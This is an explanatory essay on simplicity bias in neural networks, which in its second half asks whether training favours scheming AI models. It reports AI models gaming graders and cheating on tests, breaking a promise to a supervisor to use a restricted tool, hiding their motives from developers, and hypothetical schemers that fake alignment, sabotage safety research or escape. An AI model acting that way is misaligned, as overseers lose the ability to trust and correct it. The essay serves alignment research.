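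When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so untrained networks produced simple and complex functions about equally often. After training, this network did well on simple targets and usually found a function somewhat simpler than the target. With a standard deviation of 8, each of the simplest functions was still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but untrained networks mostly produced complex functions because there were so many more of them. After training, this network did much worse on simple targets and usually found a function more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

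A small change in the strength of the bias can have a large effect. If the probability of a function fell as 2^(-0.9K) instead of 2^(-K), the total probability of all functions of complexity K would grow as 2^(0.1K). Functions of complexity 120 would together be 1,024 times as probable as those of complexity 20.

Widening the spread of the initial weights could also affect training in other ways. But the researchers closely predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, using the untrained networks and how well functions of each complexity fit the data. With larger networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the error on new images also rose as the initial spread widened, although these systems were too large for the full calculation. The researchers attribute much of the recent progress of large models such as GPT-4 to further biases from the training process.

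Some experiments suggest that training adds little to the bias already in the map from weights to functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compares the probability that gradient descent finds a given function with the probability of getting that function by drawing random weights until some fit the data, and finds the two roughly equal. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites experiments in which this kind of guessing generalised about as well as gradient descent. Guessing is feasible only for small problems, so the comparison does not settle what happens in a large language model after long training.

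### Grokking and singular learning theory

Another account concerns the size of the weights. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples, such as sums in modular arithmetic, and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma and colleagues attributed the delay to competition between two circuits, or parts of the network that each compute an answer. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights, favours the circuit that produces the same outputs with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but a circuit that does the arithmetic does not, so with enough examples the arithmetic circuit becomes more efficient. They predicted that a network that had generalised would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough dataset, and it did.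 But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without it in a two-layer network in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), and Wilson notes that grokking also occurs in linear models.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much freedom the weights have. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the most probable solutions have the lowest free energy, which is about nL + c log n, where L is the loss per example and c is the learning coefficient. In an ordinary statistical model, c is half the number of parameters, which gives the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. Many changes to a network's weights leave its function unchanged, so c can be far smaller. For example, if two parameters matter only through their product and the best product is zero,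 c is 1/2 instead of 1. Suppose one solution has c = 10 and another has c = 100 but a loss that is lower by 0.01 per example. With 10,000 examples, the first solution's worse fit adds 100 to its free energy, but its smaller c subtracts 829, so the learner prefers it. With a million examples, the figures are 10,000 and 1,243, so the learner prefers the second solution. The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may behave differently. A small c also does not guarantee a short program, because c depends on how the model turns weights into functions.

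### Shortcuts

The same bias can make a network ignore what its designers wanted it to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other. Either half was enough to determine the label. The networks relied on the digit alone, and when the researchers scrambled the digits in the test images, accuracy fell to about chance even though the vehicles still matched the labels. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* therefore recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, since a problem that took evolution millions of years to solve is unlikely to have a trivial one.

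*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses minimum description length to predict when a network will take such a shortcut. The networks in the study had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digits were coloured, and the colours matched the labels better in some groups of images than in others. Each image also had a small watermark from a set of random patterns specific to its group. Colour is a simple cue that fails when the mix of groups changes. The watermarks are very informative, but a network has to memorise them, and they don't help with images from a new group.

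Each cue needs a fixed number of bits to describe its rule, plus more bits per image to record the errors that the rule leaves.

| Cue | Bits for the rule | Bits per image | Shortest in total for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 | Fewer than 5,000 images |
| Digit shape | 1,100 | 0.3 | 5,000 to 20,000 images |
| Watermark | 5,100 | 0.1 | More than 20,000 images |

Marty and colleagues estimated the real figures and calculated the dataset size at which the shortest description should change from one cue to another. Across their experiments, these predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which trained networks changed cues. In one set of experiments, more data moved the networks from colour to shape. In another, still more data moved them from shape to watermarks, which made them less reliable on new groups. The first change needed less data when colour was a noisier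 guide to the label, and the second needed more data when there were more watermark patterns. The networks changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

The correlation is impressive, but here a rule counts as simple, or short, if this kind of network learns it from few examples. Marty and colleagues measured a rule's length by training networks on data in which only one cue was informative and adding up the excess loss before the networks learned the rule. The experiment therefore shows that ease of learning predicts which cue a network will rely on. A rule that is short in an ordinary programming language may not be easy for a network to learn.

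### Language models as compressors

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is -log2 of the probability it gave to the token that came next. That is also the token's length in bits in an efficient code, so a model with a lower loss compresses text into fewer bits. Some people conclude that compression is intelligence. However, the receiver also needs the model to decode the text. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which is far too large to help compress one gigabyte of text but adds only 0.5% to 40 terabytes. The weights don't have to be sent if sender and receiver train identical networks on the text as it arrives, and the compressed size is then the sum of the losses during training. By this measure, a network that learns from few examples compresses better, and memorising a passage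 doesn't reduce the bits already used to send it, so the link between compression and intelligence is more plausible. But a low loss at the end of training no longer proves that the network compressed the text well, and a difference in behaviour that rarely shows up in the text hardly changes the total.

### Simple classes and simple models

Most attempts to explain why networks generalise have the same three steps: many functions fit the data, the network prefers a simple one, and simple functions generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step. The classical theorems require a class of models that cannot fit arbitrary labels, which is not the same as a class with a short description. The curves sin(ax) have only one parameter, but there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which they can fit every possible labelling. The new explanations start from a property of an individual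 function, such as low Kolmogorov complexity, smoothness or small weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that calling this property simplicity makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

The best reply is Wilson's argument that the Occam bound, in the version for an imperfect fit, applies to any single trained network, with the size of its compressed file as the description length. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 4,000 bits has a true error at most 17 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised random labels for those images must contain about 166,000 bits of information about the labels. The formula then allows a gap above 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound therefore distinguishes the two cases in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which the classical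 measures of a class's flexibility cannot do. Wilson cites a real network with millions of parameters for which a related bound limits the error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%. He also argues that larger networks often compress better after training, which would explain why adding parameters can improve generalisation.

Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that such bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. Wilson answers that real data and neural networks share a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, and he cites evidence that even networks designed for images have a useful bias for tabular data. Sterkenburg and colleagues, however, cite work finding that the standard bias is nearly optimal for images but inadequate for tabular data. They discuss justifying the bias separately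 for each field as a possible solution, but do not endorse it.

Wilson seems right that a compressed file can provide a guarantee for an individual network, which is more than Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest when they say a theorem is missing. But they are right that the guarantee doesn't explain why training finds compressible networks on real data. It also covers only the average error on new examples from the same source as the training data, so a network that had learned Marty and colleagues' colour rule could receive the same kind of guarantee as one that had learned to read the digits. The guarantee for the colour-rule network could even be tighter if its file were shorter.

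## Whether simplicity favours deceptive goals in training

Two models can perform well on every example of the kind used in training, but for different reasons. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) uses Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help ("saints"), some want to keep the child happy ("sycophants"), and some want control of the business for their own purposes ("schemers"). All of them behave well while the child is choosing. An AI model is a schemer if it performs well in training as a means to a long-term goal of its own. It behaves the same in training as a model with the intended goal, so inductive bias determines which of the two results from training.

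Hubinger considers two ways in which this bias could work. Training may be path-dependent, so that similar runs end with very different models because of what each happened to learn first. For example, copies of the language model BERT that received further training on the same data sometimes generalised quite differently. Alternatively, nearly all runs may converge on the simplest model that fits the data, as grokking suggests. Hubinger leaned slightly towards convergence but thought both were live possibilities. The simplicity argument for scheming assumes convergence and has three premises:

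1. Among models that score equally well, training favours the simplest.
2. These models differ mainly in their goals.
3. Almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming, so a schemer's goal can be very simple, while other models need a particular goal that may be complicated.

If all three claims are true, training favours schemers. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, because training changes a model that scores badly, and the changed model might no longer pursue that goal.

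In the version that Carlsmith analyses, Hubinger derives the premise about goals by treating a model's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, its optimiser (the procedure that searches for good actions) and its goal. Suppose the world model takes ten billion bits and the optimiser a million. Every model that scores well needs both, so they cancel out when models are compared, leaving only the difference between, say, a 50-bit goal and a 5,000-bit one.

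### Program length or parameters used

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. This measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity and, like it, depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for the algorithm. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a language and offers a reason why training would favour simplicity, since parameters that one part of the algorithm does not need can be used for something else that raises the reward. He warns against a third usage, in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". That usage makes the first premise true by definition, so the premise gives no information about the algorithms inside a model.

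The measured simplicity bias of small networks only partly supports the first premise. Those experiments measured the simplicity of a whole function by how well a list of its outputs compresses. Hubinger's sum instead adds up the complexity of an algorithm's parts, including its goal. The experiments did not test whether gradient descent is more likely to produce the model with the shorter goal when two models behave identically on all the training data.

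### What a simpler goal saves

The intended goal may be simple. Carlsmith points out that developers could train a model to collect gold coins, though many people assume that the intended goal is something like "act in accordance with human values". Hubinger and others have suggested that "minimise next-token prediction error" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. This is one reason Hubinger worries less about scheming in the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text.

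If the intended goal is complicated, Carlsmith next estimates the most parameters that one of its concepts could take up. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters and uses no more than 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts about as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would save less than this, because it also has to understand honesty and reward to do well in training, so its world model already contains these concepts. It could save only on the extra parameters needed to turn a concept it already has into a goal. Carlsmith gives the example of pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese aesthetic ideal of imperfection and impermanence. *Wabi-sabi* may be harder to learn, but once someone understands both, it is not obvious that pursuing it takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

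Hubinger sometimes describes the goal as a "pointer" to a concept in the world model. If the concepts were in a numbered list, the pointer would be the concept's number. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the intended goal is number 12,634, reward is number 35,364, and some goal that would lead to scheming is among the first 100. In binary, these numbers take 14, 16 and at most 7 bits, so the schemer's pointer is at least 7 bits shorter than the pointer to the intended goal. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument, although he doubts that real networks store concepts in anything like a numbered list.

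Carlsmith also estimates an upper limit on the schemer's simplicity advantage. If a model has 2^50 concepts (about 10^15), each can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. Suppose the simplest goal that leads to good performance without scheming has a pointer of about average length, and each bit takes one parameter. A schemer then saves at most 50 parameters, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

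That conclusion depends on how training responds to length. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, 50 parameters in a trillion can hardly affect the reward. But if training gave each model a weight of 2^-length, as the universal prior does with programs, a saving of 50 bits would multiply the odds of a schemer by 2^50, or about 10^15, and training would almost always produce one. If each bit saved multiplied the weight by only 2^0.1, the same 50 bits would multiply the odds by 32, and if it multiplied the weight by 2^0.01, they would multiply the odds by about 1.4. To tell whether simplicity favours schemers, we therefore need to know more than the share of the model that a goal takes up. We also need to know how strongly training weights the length of a goal, which the experiments on small networks did not measure.

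The weighting towards simplicity may be weaker for goals than for beliefs. A simple hypothesis may help a model predict correctly if the world follows a simple pattern. But a goal is neither true nor false, so simplicity cannot make it more accurate, and the success of Occam's razor in world models does not carry over to goals.

A strong preference for short goals would also lead to strange predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models with that goal, even if every training task was about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and most stories about schemers give them goals with some connection to their training. One could answer that concepts prominent in training become easier to turn into goals. But the intended goal and reward are especially prominent, so this answer also supports the alternatives to scheming. Prominence does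 seem to matter in practice. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features drive how goals generalise. This counts against predicting an agent's goal from the goal's length alone.

### Extra machinery and the cost of speed

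The calculation also leaves out reasoning that only a schemer needs. A schemer has to work out that a high score serves its goal, and when it would be safe to stop cooperating. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning could take additional parameters. If the instructions for it took 100 bits and the simpler goal saved 50, the schemer would be 50 bits longer overall, and a weight of 2^-length would make the odds about 10^15 to one against it. The strong weighting that the argument needs would therefore magnify any mistake in the premise that models differ mainly in their goals.

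The extra reasoning also takes time. Carlsmith thinks this matters more than the savings from a simpler goal, and whether he is right again depends on the measure. Suppose scheming adds 1% to a model's computation. The usual speed prior adds a penalty of one bit for each doubling of the running time, so the penalty for the extra 1% is only 0.014 bits, far less than the 50 bits saved by a simpler goal. As a share of the model's resources, however, 1% of its computation is 200 million times as large as one twenty-billionth of its parameters. Computation and parameters are not strictly comparable, but such a large difference suggests that the extra computation would outweigh the simpler goal if training favours simplicity and speed only because they free resources for better performance.

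The extra time that scheming takes could be much less than 1%. A schemer might rely on habits that normally earn a high reward and think about its long-term goal only occasionally. Developers also differ in how much they penalise long reasoning. On the other hand, a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before each token, and scheming would have to share those steps with the task.

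### The counting argument

People often combine the simplicity argument with the counting argument, that schemers are likely because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance. The counting argument does not require any schemer to be simple. A million different scheming goals would count a million times, even if each took 60 bits to specify and the intended goal took only 40. Carlsmith thinks the counting argument is strongest on its own, without any claim about what gradient descent favours.

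Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope criticised both arguments in 2024 with a parody that uses the same reasoning to predict that neural networks always overfit. A network learning to add four-digit numbers might be trained on half of the 81 million ordered pairs. Even if only two answers were possible for each remaining pair, 2^40,500,000 functions would fit the training data, and only one of them would be addition. The same reasoning implies that the network will almost certainly fail on new sums. But networks can learn arithmetic from a sample of the possible sums, so counting functions is a bad way to predict what training will find. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at about 0.1% or less.

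Carlsmith replied with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it fairly likely that he chose a Chinese one. Suppose Bob also chose among 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and went golfing. Someone counting the options would have guessed a cinema, but that wrong guess is little evidence about where Bob ate. Carlsmith thinks that counting reflects ignorance about what gradient descent favours, and that better evidence about this should replace counting.

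He also rejected the simplicity version of the parody, in which an overfitted network could be simpler than one that adds correctly because it could give the same answer to every new sum. But such a network would have to add correctly on the training examples, recognise which examples are new, and then switch to the constant answer, which does not sound simple.

The parody does refute the assumption that every function, or every goal, is equally likely, but it does not justify a figure as low as 0.1%. A network that adds correctly performs well on new examples from the same source as its training data, and so does a schemer, as long as it believes that cooperation serves its goal. That networks rarely overfit badly is therefore weak evidence about scheming. Like the 0.1% figure, Carlsmith's own estimate does not come from a measurement. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if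 developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

### When several motives score equally well

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a "behavioural selection model" of how a motive gains influence over an AI system. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to make rewarded behaviour more likely, strengthens whatever inside the system caused that behaviour. A motive therefore gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it.

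Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. At least three kinds of motive could lead the agent to earn the maximum reward. One is a desire for reward itself, or for something closely tied to it. Another is a long-term goal that the agent can pursue only if it survives training, which makes it a schemer. A third is a mixture of narrower motives, such as wanting to pass tests in coding tasks and wanting to please the scoring model elsewhere. An agent with the intended motive may earn less than an agent with any of these. If some tests contain mistakes, an agent that wants to write correct programs will fail them, while one that wants reward will pass them.

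The three kinds score equally well in this simple picture, so Mallen and Shlegeris turn to priors, meaning every influence other than the reward for behaviour. Simplicity might favour schemers and reward-seekers over mixtures, because one general motive could take fewer parameters than many specific ones. Speed might favour mixtures, because a habit that fits the situation needs little reasoning. Speed might also favour reward-seekers over schemers, because they do not have to work out why reward is useful. Earlier training on human text matters too. Many current models also never discover some ways of cheating that would have earned them more reward.

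Seeking reward is also a general motive that can be stated briefly, which weakens the step from "training favours simple goals" to "training favours schemers". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously models that want something close to reward. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a model that wants influence over how it behaves after training. Such a model would hide its motives from developers in cases where a pure reward-seeker would take the reward on offer and reveal itself. Schemers may also score below the maximum if they sabotage safety research or try to escape, so the assumption of equal scores is only approximate.

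### Experiments on reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to measure one of these motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader (the automated process that scores its output) changes its behaviour. They further trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. If the first copy used comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the users' preferences instead would have a negative gap.

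The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise during the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by using it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the same study, gives the results:

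| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents made the early version break its promise less often under both beliefs, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two copies accounts for this effect. The method also gave sensible results for models whose motives the researchers knew. It identified the right authority for three models trained to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

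These results bear mainly on the premise that models with similar scores differ in their goals. They make it more credible that reinforcement learning changes what a model's good behaviour depends on, but they do not show that it does so by favouring simple goals. The measure also cannot distinguish a model that wants a grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other goal, so one would expect a rising gap from both reward-seekers and schemers.

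The effect may also be specific to certain models or training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

One explanation for a rising gap is the variety of the training tasks. Suppose a model practises 1,000 times, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that works for only one kind can earn reward ten times, but a policy of working out what the grader rewards can earn it all 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability can be offset by multiplying the diversity by a roughly fixed factor. With enough diversity, a low initial probability, whether it comes from complexity or anything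 else, is only a temporary disadvantage.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, turns such reasoning into a general framework for the pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it on language models. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

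A trait can also spread because it happens to occur in successful answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that each possible answer either has or lacks, the change in the trait's frequency equals the covariance between having the trait and the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often and only the first has the trait. If a training step raises the first answer's probability to 60%, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8, the covariance is 0.1, and the trait's frequency rises from 50% to 60%. In a toy environment, the researchers kept the rewards the same and changed only how the trait was distributed over the answers. The reward rose in the same way each time, but the change in the trait's frequency varied.

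In all of this work, a motive spreads because it is useful in many tasks or accompanies rewarded behaviour, and the length of its description has no direct effect. The same pressures could favour a schemer over a model with narrow habits, since a schemer also has a reason to do well at every task. They would not by themselves favour a schemer over a reward-seeker, which does equally well without a further goal.
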